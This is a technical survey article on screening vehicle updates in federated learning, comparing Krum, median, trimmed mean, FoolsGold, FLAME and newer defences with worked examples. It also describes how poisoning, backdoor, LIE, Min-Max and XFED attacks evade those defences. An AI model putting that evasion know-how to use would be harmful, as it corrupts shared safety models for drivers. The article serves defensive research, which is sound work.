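# Screening vehicle updates at edge nodes in federated learning: defences against faulty and malicious clients

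## How vehicles train a shared model through edge nodes, and how updates go wrong

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many devices without gathering the data in one place. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only an update, which is either the copy's new parameters or the change in them. In vehicular federated learning, the devices are cars and other road vehicles, and the model might classify road surfaces or detect pedestrians. Updates usually go first to an edge node, a computer near the vehicles. It may be an edge server, a roadside unit (a fixed radio and computing station that serves the vehicles in its range) or a vehicle acting as cluster head for its neighbours. The edge node then combines the updates into one, which is called aggregation.

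Some updates are useless because a camera is dirty or the vehicle has hardly any data. Others come from attackers who want the model to fail. The raw data never leave the vehicle, so nobody at the edge node can check the pictures behind an update. Screening means deciding before aggregation which updates to accept, reject or give less weight, and it has to rely on the updates and any other information available at the edge node.

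### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google with phones in mind. A round starts when the server sends the current model $w_t$ to a group of clients. Client $k$ makes one or more passes over its own $n_k$ examples, nudging the parameters at each step in the direction that lowers its prediction error (the loss), and uploads the result $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average,

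$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples across all the clients taking part. This rule is federated averaging, and the new model starts the next round.

Sending every vehicle the same starting model is essential. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models trained from different random starting points, the averaged model performed badly, but when the two shared a starting point, it performed better than either of them.

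The weights $n_k/n$ are vulnerable because the server knows $n_k$ only from the client's own report. If five vehicles hold 1,000 examples each and one of them claims 4,000, that vehicle gets half of the total weight. For this reason, *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026), a defence for road-condition models, gives every accepted vehicle the same weight. The original paper listed "clients that never respond or send corrupted updates" among the practical issues outside its scope.

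The edge layer came later. A cloud server can reach millions of clients, but over slow and unpredictable connections, while an edge server has quick connections to only a few. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning*, put the two together. After every $\kappa_1$ local training steps, each edge server $\ell$ averages the models of its own clients $\mathcal{C}^\ell$:

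$$w^{\ell} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}^\ell} |\mathcal{D}_i|\, w_i}{|\mathcal{D}^\ell|},$$

where $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the number of examples at client $i$ and $|\mathcal{D}^\ell|$ the total under that edge server. After $\kappa_2$ such edge averages, the cloud server averages the edge models in the same way, again weighting by data. The cloud therefore takes part only once every $\kappa_1\kappa_2$ local steps. For a fixed product, Liu and colleagues found that a small $\kappa_1$ and a large $\kappa_2$ keep the result closer to what central training would give, so it pays to average often at the edge. The security side of this is less comfortable. With $\kappa_2 = 6$, a bad vehicle can enter five edge averages, each of which goes back to its neighbours as their new starting point, before the cloud server receives anything at all.

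### Where screening can happen

A roadside unit receives each vehicle's update separately. It also has the update's arrival time and a record of which vehicles are in range, and it may hold a trusted dataset, a clean set of examples for testing updates. *Anti-Byzantine Attacks Enabled Vehicle Selection for Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) places its screening at the roadside unit. However, a roadside unit lacks a history of each vehicle, because vehicles drive out of range and tend to identify themselves with pseudonym certificates, short-lived credentials that prove registration but hide the long-term identity.

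A cluster head also receives individual updates from the vehicles in its cluster. *Secure Cluster-Based Hierarchical Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (HaghighiFard and Coleri, 2025) describes a system in which the cluster head screens its members' updates, averages those that remain and sends the average to a central server in the mobile network. Because the cluster head moves with the traffic, it may stay in contact with its members for longer than a fixed station would. But it is itself a vehicle, so it may also be faulty or malicious.

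When cluster heads or edge servers combine vehicles' updates, the central server receives only averages. It can compare one cluster with another, but if an average includes a poisoned update, the server has to accept or reject the whole average, including the honest updates. *FedTrident* has no edge layer, so the server receives every participating vehicle's model and can track a vehicle from round to round. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) also screens individual vehicles' updates in the cloud and drops those far from the majority, but its guarantee no longer holds once attackers control more of the fleet than the aggregation rule can tolerate. Some designs, such as *SHFL* (2024), screen twice, selecting clients at the edge and using a separate optimisation step in the cloud to limit the damage from poisoned edge models.

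Some designs have no server. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), each vehicle averages its model with those of the neighbours it can currently reach, and a poisoned model can spread from car to car.

### An update as an arrow

Screening an update requires a way to measure it. The usual way is to treat the update as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. Real models have thousands or millions of parameters, but two are enough to show the idea.

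Say an honest vehicle's update is $u = (3, 4)$: raise the first parameter by 3 and the second by 4. Its length, or norm, is $\|u\| = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. To compare its direction with that of another update $v$, take the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

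| Other update | Norm | Cosine with (3, 4) | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5 | 0.96 | Another honest vehicle on similar roads |
| (12, 16) | 20 | 1 | The honest update, multiplied by four |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | −1 | The honest update, reversed |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | Unusual data, or an attack |

If a normal update is (3, 4), a length test catches (12, 16) but misses (−3, −4), while a direction test catches (−3, −4) but misses (12, 16), which is why many defences use both. Plain averaging checks neither length nor direction. If four equally weighted vehicles send (3, 4) and a fifth sends (−12, −16), the average is (0, 0) and the shared model does not change that round.

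### What is different about vehicles

Phones can wait until they are charging and on wi-fi. A car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) crosses the range of a roadside unit with a 500-metre radius in 50 seconds at most, and within that time it may have to download the model, train and upload. The time it has left is easy to estimate. Let $\Delta$ be the vehicle's position relative to the edge node, $v$ its velocity and $R$ the radius of coverage. If the vehicle holds its course, it leaves after the time $D$ that solves

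$$\|\Delta + vD\| = R, \quad D > 0.$$

*Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026) uses this residual time to judge whether a vehicle can safely hand a computing task to an edge server, and the same calculation applies to training. *Sense4FL* (2025) checks whether computing and upload time together fit within the round's deadline, assuming the lowest data rate expected anywhere in the coverage area. In *Mobility-Aware Federated Learning* (2024), the server waits a limited time, then aggregates the updates it has received from vehicles still on the covered stretch of road. *Dynamic Scheduling for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications Enhanced Federated Learning* (2024) lets vehicles that are not training relay updates from those that are.

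One answer to late updates is to stop waiting. In asynchronous training, the version Zhang and colleagues use, the roadside unit mixes each vehicle's model into the shared one as it arrives,

$$w_{\text{new}} = \beta\, w_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\, w_k,$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, after scaling $w_k$ down according to the vehicle's training and upload delay. Slow vehicles no longer hold up the rest. Their models may be stale, though: while a vehicle was training, the shared model moved on, and it is now contributing to a version it never started from. Asynchronous training also takes something away from the defender. Rules such as Krum, the median and the trimmed mean judge updates against one another, and here they come in one at a time.

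Even in synchronous rounds, an edge node may have few updates to compare. Zhang and colleagues simulate five vehicles at one roadside unit, while HaghighiFard and Coleri simulate 25 or 50 vehicles in a square kilometre, split among clusters. In a group of five, three attackers are enough to break the honest majority that many defences assume. Small groups also weaken statistical tests. A common one flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, but with ten or fewer values no value can be that far away, however extreme, because it pulls the mean towards itself and increases the standard deviation.

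Vehicles also hold uneven data. *FedPylot* (2024) distinguishes three forms that matter for driving: the same object can look different from one vehicle to the next because of weather or location, the mix of objects can differ, and the amount of data can differ. *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2025) adds driving habits to the causes and notes that the resulting gap between local and shared parameters builds up over the rounds.

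*FedCKA* (Verhoog, Ünal and Caesar, 2026) measured how much this harms detection, using real driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. Each of five clients had data from one combination of city, time of day and weather. The client for clear Boston days had 265 training scenes and the one for rainy Singapore nights had 13. Singapore scenes contained on average three times as many labelled motorcycles as Boston scenes, and Boston scenes contained more than twice as many cars. On a detection score from 0 to 1, a model trained on all the data in one place averaged 0.66, clients training alone averaged 0.57, and federated averaging scored 0.37.

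The average does not show how differently the clients fared. With federated averaging, the rainy-night client rose from 0.08 alone to 0.33, although these figures are rough because they come from only three validation scenes. The clear-night client also gained, but all three daytime clients lost, and the largest of them fell from 0.64 to 0.37. No client in that experiment was malicious. The daytime clients did worse because honest updates from different driving conditions conflicted, and averaging them produced a model poorly suited to daytime.

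### Unreliable vehicles and malicious ones

An unreliable vehicle may send poor updates unintentionally because its sensors are failing, it has too few examples to learn from, a weak link loses its packets, or its model is stale. Zhang and colleagues distinguish such a vehicle from attacked ones in their simulation. Their "bad" vehicle has less data, a slower computer and noise in its model, and a learned selection policy is meant to exclude it. A separate test covers vehicles whose data or labels somebody has tampered with.

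Faulty and malicious vehicles are harder to tell apart in practice. HaghighiFard and Coleri point out that an update of abnormal length may come from a broken sensor, a data error or deliberate noise. Their reliability score, a running record of each vehicle's behaviour, also falls when bad radio conditions stop updates from arriving. The cause hardly matters in a single round, since a useless update should be excluded whatever its cause. It matters over many rounds because a vehicle with a bad link deserves another chance once the link improves, whereas an attacker can study the screening and adapt to it.

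Attacks differ first in whether the attacker changes the training data or the update. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the data and the vehicle then trains as usual. One attack simulated by Zhang and colleagues, for example, inverts the brightness of every traffic-sign image. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself. The vehicle might train normally on its sign images, then multiply the result by ten before sending it. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) rates model poisoning as the stronger attack, because the update need not resemble anything ordinary training would produce. Liu and Papadimitratos worry more about data poisoning, because it takes little skill or computing power and is harder to notice from outside. Both views can be right, since the first concerns how much damage an attack can do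 and the second how likely it is.

The aim can differ too. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy across the board, so that a detector starts missing cars, cyclists and pedestrians alike. A targeted attack leaves most of the model working and spoils one chosen thing, for instance the detection of motorcycles. Four particular attacks recur in the vehicular literature:

- **Added noise.** The vehicle adds random numbers to its honest update, sending $g + \mathcal{N}(m, \sigma^2 I)$ in place of $g$. A pedestrian detector that averages in enough of this learns slowly or not at all.
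- **Gradient ascent.** Honest training moves against the gradient of the loss, by $-\eta \nabla L$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The attacker sends $+\eta \nabla L$. If the honest step would have made the model better at spotting cyclists, this one makes it worse by about as much. The length is unchanged, as with (−3, −4) above.
- **Label flipping.** The attacker relabels examples of one class, the source, as another, the target, such as "uneven" road as "smooth", and leaves the images alone.
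- **Backdoor.** The attacker teaches the model a hidden response to a trigger. A sign classifier might read every stop sign correctly except those with a small yellow sticker, which it takes for speed limits. On clean inputs the model behaves normally, as *FAROS* (2026) stresses, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal it.

Researchers disagree about how much harm a few mislabelled datasets can do. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites measurements in which this kind of poisoning had little effect because averaging diluted it. Averaging dilutes a bad update much less at an edge node with five vehicles, where each has a fifth of the weight, than at a server with thousands of clients.

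*Compression Footprints* warns that malicious updates can degrade the model even when their values, distances and directions look plausible.

### The honest vehicle that looks like an attacker

Suppose most vehicles near a roadside unit have been driving on dry asphalt and one has just come down an icy mountain road. The shared model was trained on little data from icy roads, so its loss on that vehicle's data is high, and the update needed to correct it points in an unusual direction. That update may well be the (4, −3) in the table. A vehicle that has been labelling ice as "dry" would also show a high loss and an unusual direction.

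Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, studied this overlap on image-classification tasks. Clients with rare data have a high loss because the model has not yet learned their data well. Clients with wrong labels have a high loss because the model learns the correct pattern first, so early in training its predictions don't match their labels. Either group can have the higher loss, depending on how rare the data are and how many labels are wrong. In theory the two loss distributions can coincide completely, and then no threshold on loss alone will separate the groups. Wu and colleagues propose also measuring how cleanly the model's internal features fall into separate groups on a client's data, which does not depend on the labels. A high loss with poor separation suggests hard data, while a high loss with good separation suggests wrong labels. This looks sound for accidental labelling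 errors but is less reassuring against an attacker, since each client computes both numbers itself and could report false ones.

*FUSE* (2026) reports how often screening gets this wrong in a variant of federated learning that deliberately gives more weight to clients the model serves badly. An existing defence that screens by norm rejected 22.2 to 35.7% of the honest submissions in the highest-loss fifth, and 91.7% under the worst attack, while stopping only 61.1 to 68.6% of the malicious ones. The extra weight may lengthen the updates of high-loss clients, so the defence might make fewer mistakes under plain federated averaging. The method proposed in *FUSE* rejected at most 9.7% of the same honest group and removed at least 85.7% of the malicious submissions.

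A false alarm can damage a vehicle's reputation, exclude it from later rounds and lose it any payment for taking part, according to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025). It can also harm other drivers, because the shared model can learn from unusual data only through the vehicles that hold it. In the experiment by Verhoog and colleagues, screening out the smallest client would have removed all 13 training scenes of rain at night.

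## Combining updates by comparing them with one another

An edge node that holds no clean data can still compare the updates it receives with one another. Most rules for doing this come from research on distributed computing, where $n$ machines share the training and up to $f$ of them may send anything. That literature calls such machines Byzantine, whether they are faulty or malicious. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, include software bugs, network asynchrony and biased local data among the causes. Vehicular designs have borrowed the rules with little change. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, for example, relies on two of them, Krum and the median, but does not simulate how they would perform in its setting.

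### Why one vehicle can control an average

Suppose five vehicles each send an update with a single parameter. Four honest vehicles send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.3, and a malicious one sends −20. The honest updates average 1.075, but all five average −3.14, so the shared model moves in the wrong direction.

The attacker could have produced any other result. The honest values add up to 4.3, so the attacker sends $5U - 4.3$ to make the average equal $U$. An earlier version of the Krum paper, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), proves that an attacker can do this under any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights. The attacker needs to know what the others sent to hit a target exactly, but can do damage without knowing it.

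Choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others protects against one attacker but not against two. Suppose the four honest vehicles send the same values as before, one attacker sends 100 and an accomplice sends 20.86. The average of all six values is then 20.86. The average of a set of points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them, so the rule chooses the accomplice's update. The attacker sends 100 only to pull the average away from the honest values.

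### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues solved this by ignoring the distant updates when scoring each candidate. They called the rule Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. For every update $u_i$, the edge node finds the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to it, a set written $N_i$, and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|u_i - u_j\|^2.$$

The method selects the update with the lowest score as the result and discards the rest. With five vehicles and one assumed attacker, each update's score uses its two nearest neighbours.

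| Update | Two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 (or 1.3) | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.13 |
| −20 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 877.81 |

Krum returns 1.0. Computing the scores for $n$ updates to a model with $d$ parameters takes time of order $n^2(d + \log n)$, because the edge node needs the distance between every pair of updates. Ten vehicles make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so the computing time matters more to a central server than to a roadside unit.

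The guarantee needs $n > 2f + 2$, which *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes as $n \geq 2f+3$. Ten vehicles can therefore include at most three attackers, and five can include only one. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a version that discards only the $f$ farthest updates when scoring and tolerates any $f < n/2$, which allows four attackers in ten. This change can alter the result even when the attack is crude. In the five-vehicle example, each score would use three neighbours, and the rule would select 1.1.

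Staying under the limit is not enough, however. The 2017 proof also assumes that honest machines draw their training examples independently from the same source, and that their gradients lie close together compared with the length of the true gradient $g$. If $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an honest gradient from $g$, and $q = n-f$ is the number of honest machines, the condition is

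$$\|g\| > c\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma, \qquad c^2 = 2q + \frac{2f\,[(f+1)(q-1)-1]}{q-f-2}.$$

For ten vehicles and two attackers, $c$ equals 6, so the true gradient must be more than six times as long as the typical honest error. For three attackers the factor is 9.1. Larger training batches reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many examples. The condition becomes even harder to meet late in training, when the gradient shrinks. A fleet spread over dry, wet and icy roads violates the assumption of identical data from the start.

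Krum also throws away $n-1$ updates in every round. Multi-Krum keeps more of them, averaging the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. In the example, $m = 4$ keeps all four honest values and returns 1.075, exactly the honest average. Practitioners have long preferred it. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proved a form of resilience for the version that tolerates $f < n/2$, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, have since put bounds on a coefficient that measures the worst error a rule can make:

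$$\kappa^\star = \sup \frac{\|F(u_1,\dots,u_n) - \bar u_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|u_i - \bar u_S\|^2}.$$

Here $F$ is the combining rule, $S$ is the honest group of $n-f$ vehicles and $\bar u_S$ is the average of their updates. The numerator is the squared error of the result, and the denominator is the spread of the honest updates around their average. When Krum returns 1.0 in the example, the squared error is 0.0056, the spread is 0.0219 and the ratio is 0.26. The supremum is the worst such ratio over all sets of updates and all choices of honest group.

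The bounds from Bareilles and colleagues give the following values for ten vehicles, using the version of the scores that tolerates $f < n/2$ and letting Multi-Krum average $n-f$ updates:

| Attackers among ten | Krum: $\kappa^\star$ at most | Multi-Krum: $\kappa^\star$ at most | Lowest value possible for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 0.75 |
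| 4 | 17.5 | 17.3 | 2.0 |

Krum's bound is only slightly tighter than the $6(1 + f/(n-2f))$ in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). The gain from averaging is much larger, but it has nearly disappeared when four vehicles in ten are malicious. The last column is $f/(n-2f)$, which grows without limit as the malicious share approaches half. No combining rule can remove that term, because when the honest and malicious groups are nearly equal in size, the updates alone don't show which group is honest. Every bound is also multiplied by the spread of the honest updates, so a fleet with very uneven data gets a weak guarantee even when attackers are few.

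### The median and the trimmed mean

Krum accepts or rejects whole updates. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, which Dong Yin and colleagues analysed for distributed learning in 2018, treat each parameter separately. For the median, the edge node lines up the $n$ values of parameter $j$ and takes the middle one:

$$F(u)_j = \operatorname{median}(u_{1j}, \dots, u_{nj}).$$

For the trimmed mean, it sorts the values as $u_{(1)j} \le \dots \le u_{(n)j}$, drops $b$ at each end and averages what remains:

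$$F(u)_j = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} u_{(i)j}.$$

In the five-vehicle example, the sorted values are −20, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The median is 1.0. Dropping one value at each end and averaging the other three also gives 1.0. This removes the −20 but also the 1.3 from an honest vehicle, because the edge node always trims both ends. If that vehicle was the only one that had driven on ice, the average contains nothing it learned about that parameter. With ten vehicles and $b=3$, the edge node discards six of the ten values for every parameter, however many attackers there are.

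Both rules need an honest majority, and the trimmed mean also needs $b$ to be at least the number of attackers, which is rarely known at an edge node. Setting $b$ too low leaves poisoned values in the average, while setting it too high turns the trimmed mean into the median. Sorting takes $O(d\,n\log n)$ time, which grows more slowly with the number of vehicles than the time Krum takes to compute pairwise distances.

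Combining updates parameter by parameter helps on a bad radio link, where transmission errors can corrupt different parameters in different updates. If five vehicles should all send (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), but errors turn a different entry of each update into 50, every parameter still has four correct values, so the median recovers (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Krum has to return one of the five updates, and each contains an error. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no rule that outputs one of the received updates can withstand corruption scattered across parameters in this way.

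The corresponding weakness is that the median can discard what only a few vehicles have learned. If only one of five vehicles has seen motorcycles, the parameters that matter only for motorcycles may receive one useful update and four near zero. The median is then near zero, and the model learns almost nothing about motorcycles in that round. Plain averaging would have kept about a fifth of the useful update.

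### Similarity and clustering: FoolsGold and FLAME

FoolsGold, which Clement Fung and colleagues proposed in 2018, looks for updates that resemble each other too closely. Its target is a single attacker who controls many clients and gives them all the same aim. Honest clients have different data, so the argument goes, and their updates should differ more than the attacker's do. The server adds up each client's past updates into a vector $h_i$, compares every pair by cosine similarity and gives each client a weight that starts from

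$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(h_i, h_j),$$

before some rescaling. This needs no honest majority, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. It does need honest vehicles to be different from each other, which traffic does not guarantee. Two honest vehicles on similar roads might have the histories (3, 4) and (4, 3), with a cosine of 0.96. Each would get a starting weight of 0.04, while a lone attacker with the history (4, −3) would get 0.72. FoolsGold also needs each vehicle's history, which a roadside unit usually lacks.

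FLAME, from Thien Duc Nguyen and colleagues in 2022, makes the opposite assumption, that the largest group of similar updates is honest. It clusters the updates by cosine distance and keeps a cluster only if it contains more than half of them. It then shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length $S$,

$$\tilde u_i = u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\|u_i\|}\right),$$

averages the results and adds a little random noise to blur any backdoor that has survived. If the median length is 5, the update (12, 16) passes the direction test but shrinks to (3, 4). The cost again lies mainly in comparing every pair. Ten vehicles must produce a cluster of at least six, so uneven data can leave the edge node with no acceptable cluster, or with one that excludes every unusual road.

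### How small groups break the honest majority

Apart from FoolsGold, these rules depend on the malicious share among the updates being combined, and not on the share in the whole fleet. The two can differ a lot when an edge node has only a few vehicles. Take a fleet of 100 with 20 malicious vehicles, and let ten of the 100 at random take part in each round at one edge node. The number of malicious vehicles $X$ among the ten follows the hypergeometric distribution:

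$$P(X = k) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}.$$

The terms from $k=5$ to 10 add up to 0.0255, so in about 2.5% of rounds half or more of the group is malicious and no majority rule can give a guarantee. The condition for Krum in its original form already fails with four attackers, and the terms from $k=4$ upwards add up to 0.110, or about 11% of rounds. Over 60 independent rounds, the chance that half or more of the group is malicious in at least one round is $1 - (1-0.0255)^{60}$, or about 79%.

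The same calculation for other group sizes shows how quickly the problem grows:

| Vehicles in the group | Half or more malicious, per round | Original Krum's limit exceeded, per round | Half or more malicious at least once in 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3% | 26% | 96% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 11% | 79% |
| 20 | 0.06% | 0.4% | 4% |

An attack may still fail in a round where the guarantee is lost, and later honest rounds may repair some of the damage. In other respects, the table understates the risk. It assumes that vehicles mix at random, but an attacker with three compromised cars can drive all three to the same roadside unit. Vehicles also stay in range for several rounds, so a bad group may persist. The edge node could wait for more vehicles before combining their models, but then the earliest models grow stale and some of their senders drive away.

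### Attackers who stay close to honest updates

An update of −20 among values near 1 is easy to detect, but a poisoned update can also be closer to the majority than an unusual honest one. Suppose three vehicles on dry roads send 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, an honest vehicle on ice sends 3.0, and an attacker sends 0.7. Multi-Krum with one assumed attacker keeps the four updates with the lowest scores. The attacker's score is 0.13 and that of the vehicle on ice is 7.61, so Multi-Krum keeps the poisoned update and discards the honest 3.0. The average of the four remaining updates is 0.925, while the average of the honest updates is 1.5.

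Bareilles and colleagues use a more symmetrical case to prove a lower bound on Multi-Krum's error. In a version with ten vehicles, three send −1, four send 0 and three send a value just below 1. Multi-Krum, set for three attackers, keeps the zeros and the values just below 1, because these are slightly closer to the middle than the −1s, and returns about 0.43. If the vehicles that sent values just below 1 were the attackers, the correct average was −0.43. An attacker could arrange this by observing what an honest minority sends and sending values of the opposite sign, slightly closer to zero.

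Two standard attacks exploit such gaps. "A little is enough", usually shortened to LIE, shifts the average honest update slightly in a harmful direction. Min-Max shifts it further, until the malicious update's greatest distance from any honest update equals the greatest distance between two honest ones. Both attacks benefit from the size of modern models. A shift of 0.01 in each of a million parameters moves an update by a Euclidean distance of 10, which does not stand out if honest updates differ by more than that.

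A small calculation shows how this affects Krum. In a space with very many dimensions, random deviations lie almost at right angles to each other. Suppose eight honest updates each deviate from their true centre by a distance $r$, all at right angles, so that any two are $\sqrt{2}\,r$ apart. Two attackers send identical updates, also at distance $r$ from the centre, but in a harmful direction at right angles to the honest deviations. The malicious updates are then as far from the honest updates as the honest updates are from one another, which satisfies Min-Max. Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its six nearest neighbours and selects the one with the lowest score. An honest update scores $6 \times 2r^2 = 12r^2$. A malicious update scores only $5 \times 2r^2 = 10r^2$, because its distance to the other malicious update is zero. Krum therefore selects a malicious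 update, even though there are only two attackers and the limit is three. Averaging would have diluted the malicious updates, and the honest deviations would largely have cancelled because they point in different directions.

Until recently one could object that such attacks need coordination. The attackers have to know roughly what honest vehicles are sending, agree on a direction and stay in touch, which is difficult across thousands of devices. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, removed that requirement. In XFED each compromised client works alone and sees only its own data and the shared models that the server sends to everyone. It trains honestly to get a model $w$, then moves it a distance $\mu$ towards zero:

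$$w' = w - \mu\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

With $\mu = 1$, an honest model (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2). All clients in a round start from the same shared model, so their trained models are similar and the attackers shift their models in nearly the same direction without communicating.

The harder part is choosing $\mu$, which should be as large as possible without standing out. XFED estimates it from the shared model's history. For each parameter, the client records how much the shared model changed from round to round, takes the median change and adds a multiple of the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds cannot distort. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$. This assumes that once training has settled, honest models in a round are about as far from each other as successive shared models are.

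Mouri and colleagues tested this on six datasets, usually with 20% of clients malicious. XFED reduced accuracy under Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold and FLAME, and it often did more harm than attacks whose participants cooperate. FoolsGold did badly against few attackers, better against more, and worse again when their share was high. On handwritten digits, 5% malicious clients were enough to break FoolsGold and FLAME. Most of these experiments gave every client similar data, so uneven data cannot explain the failures. In vehicles, a compromised software update could spread such an attack to many cars at once, and the cars would not need to contact one another afterwards.

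### What recent tests show

In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well these rules protect against attacks and how much accuracy they lose when nobody attacks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 20 clients. Malicious clients switched at random between sending honest and poisoned updates.

| Rule | No attack | 10% malicious, LIE | 10% malicious, Min-Max | 60% malicious, LIE |
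|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 37.1% | 43.3% | 16.8% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 71.4% | 17.2% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 32.6% | 16.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 38.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

With no attacker present, the median lost 20 percentage points, and under both attacks it did worse than plain averaging. The trimmed mean lost almost nothing without an attacker but gave almost no protection. Krum lost 8.5 points without an attacker and stayed at about that level with 10% of clients malicious, so the unfavourable geometry described above either does not arise in every round or does little harm when it does. With 60% of clients malicious, every rule that relies on an honest majority failed.

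EnCAgg still worked because it accepts the cluster of updates around clients known to be honest, whether or not that cluster is the largest. The server must know at least two such clients. It projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, which tends to separate the poisoned ones, and uses the distance between two known honest updates as the clustering radius. Honest updates from unusual data often fall just outside the accepted cluster, so a small neural network generates artificial points along its edge, and a second round of clustering uses these points to connect nearby updates to the cluster. The artificial points are excluded from the final average.

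Zhang and colleagues tested an obvious way round this, in which malicious updates look honest in the two visible directions and do their damage in the others. With 60% malicious clients, EnCAgg still reached 94.7% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for Krum. The requirement for known honest clients is a more serious problem. A city might use its own buses for this, but two of them would have to be in range of the edge node in every round. The experiments also required at least five neighbours to form a cluster, a minimum that a roadside unit with five vehicles could rarely meet.

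A driving experiment suggests different conclusions about some of these rules. In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a braking and spacing controller in a simulated copy of a Baltimore highway. The vehicles learned by trial and reward in ten parallel simulations, and two of the ten learners were malicious. The experiment scored each rule by the share of test scenarios without a collision. Every rule in the table scored 100% with no attack.

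| Rule | Attacks (of eight) with no collisions | Under Min-Max | Under an attacker who knows the rule and all updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0 | 12.7% | 14.5% |
| Krum | 3 | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| Median | 4 | 100% | 11.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 4 | 100% | 7.1% |
| FoolsGold | 4 | 8.1% | 9.8% |
| FLAME | 5 | 12.0% | 8.9% |

Two malicious learners in ten is within Krum's limit, yet Krum failed against five of the eight attacks. Min-Max defeated Krum but not the median in the highway experiment, the reverse of its result on the photographs. The task, the model or the number of clients might be responsible, since all three differed between the experiments. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey of work since 2017, complain that defences are hard to compare because researchers use different datasets, ways of dividing them and attack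 settings. A good result on someone else's benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a road authority choosing a rule.

SecApp, the defence proposed with the highway experiment, had no collisions under any of the eight attacks. It first keeps the updates that are within a distance $\psi$ of more than half of the group, and picks the one nearest their average as a reference. It then accepts every update that is at most $\lambda$ times as far from the previous round's result as the reference is. Performance held with up to 40% of clients malicious and fell sharply when more than half were. It also depended on the settings. Under the Min-Sum attack, the no-collision rate was 100% with $\psi = 1$ and 28.9% with $\psi = 10$. With $\psi = 0.1$, the filter rejected so many honest updates that the rate fell to 82.1% even without an attacker. Since $\psi$ is an absolute distance, whoever sets it must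 already know how far apart honest updates normally are.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle than the problems above. Over 2,000 rounds, Zhang and colleagues measured 10 seconds for SecApp, 46 for FABA and 48 for FLTrust. FABA repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average, while FLTrust compares updates with one the server computes from clean data. These totals amount to between 5 and 24 milliseconds a round on a powerful desktop machine, for a network with roughly 130,000 weights. A camera model may be hundreds of times larger and a roadside computer may be slower, but a vehicle that stays in range for 50 seconds would still spend most of that time training and transmitting.

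FLTrust was also the only defence to withstand XFED consistently. Mouri and colleagues recommend it wherever the server can collect a small clean dataset, and otherwise suggest Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. For ten vehicles at an edge node, that limit allows one attacker at most. Even if only 10 vehicles in a fleet of 100 are malicious, a random group of ten will contain two or more of them in about 26% of rounds.

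## Testing updates against clean data held by the roadside unit

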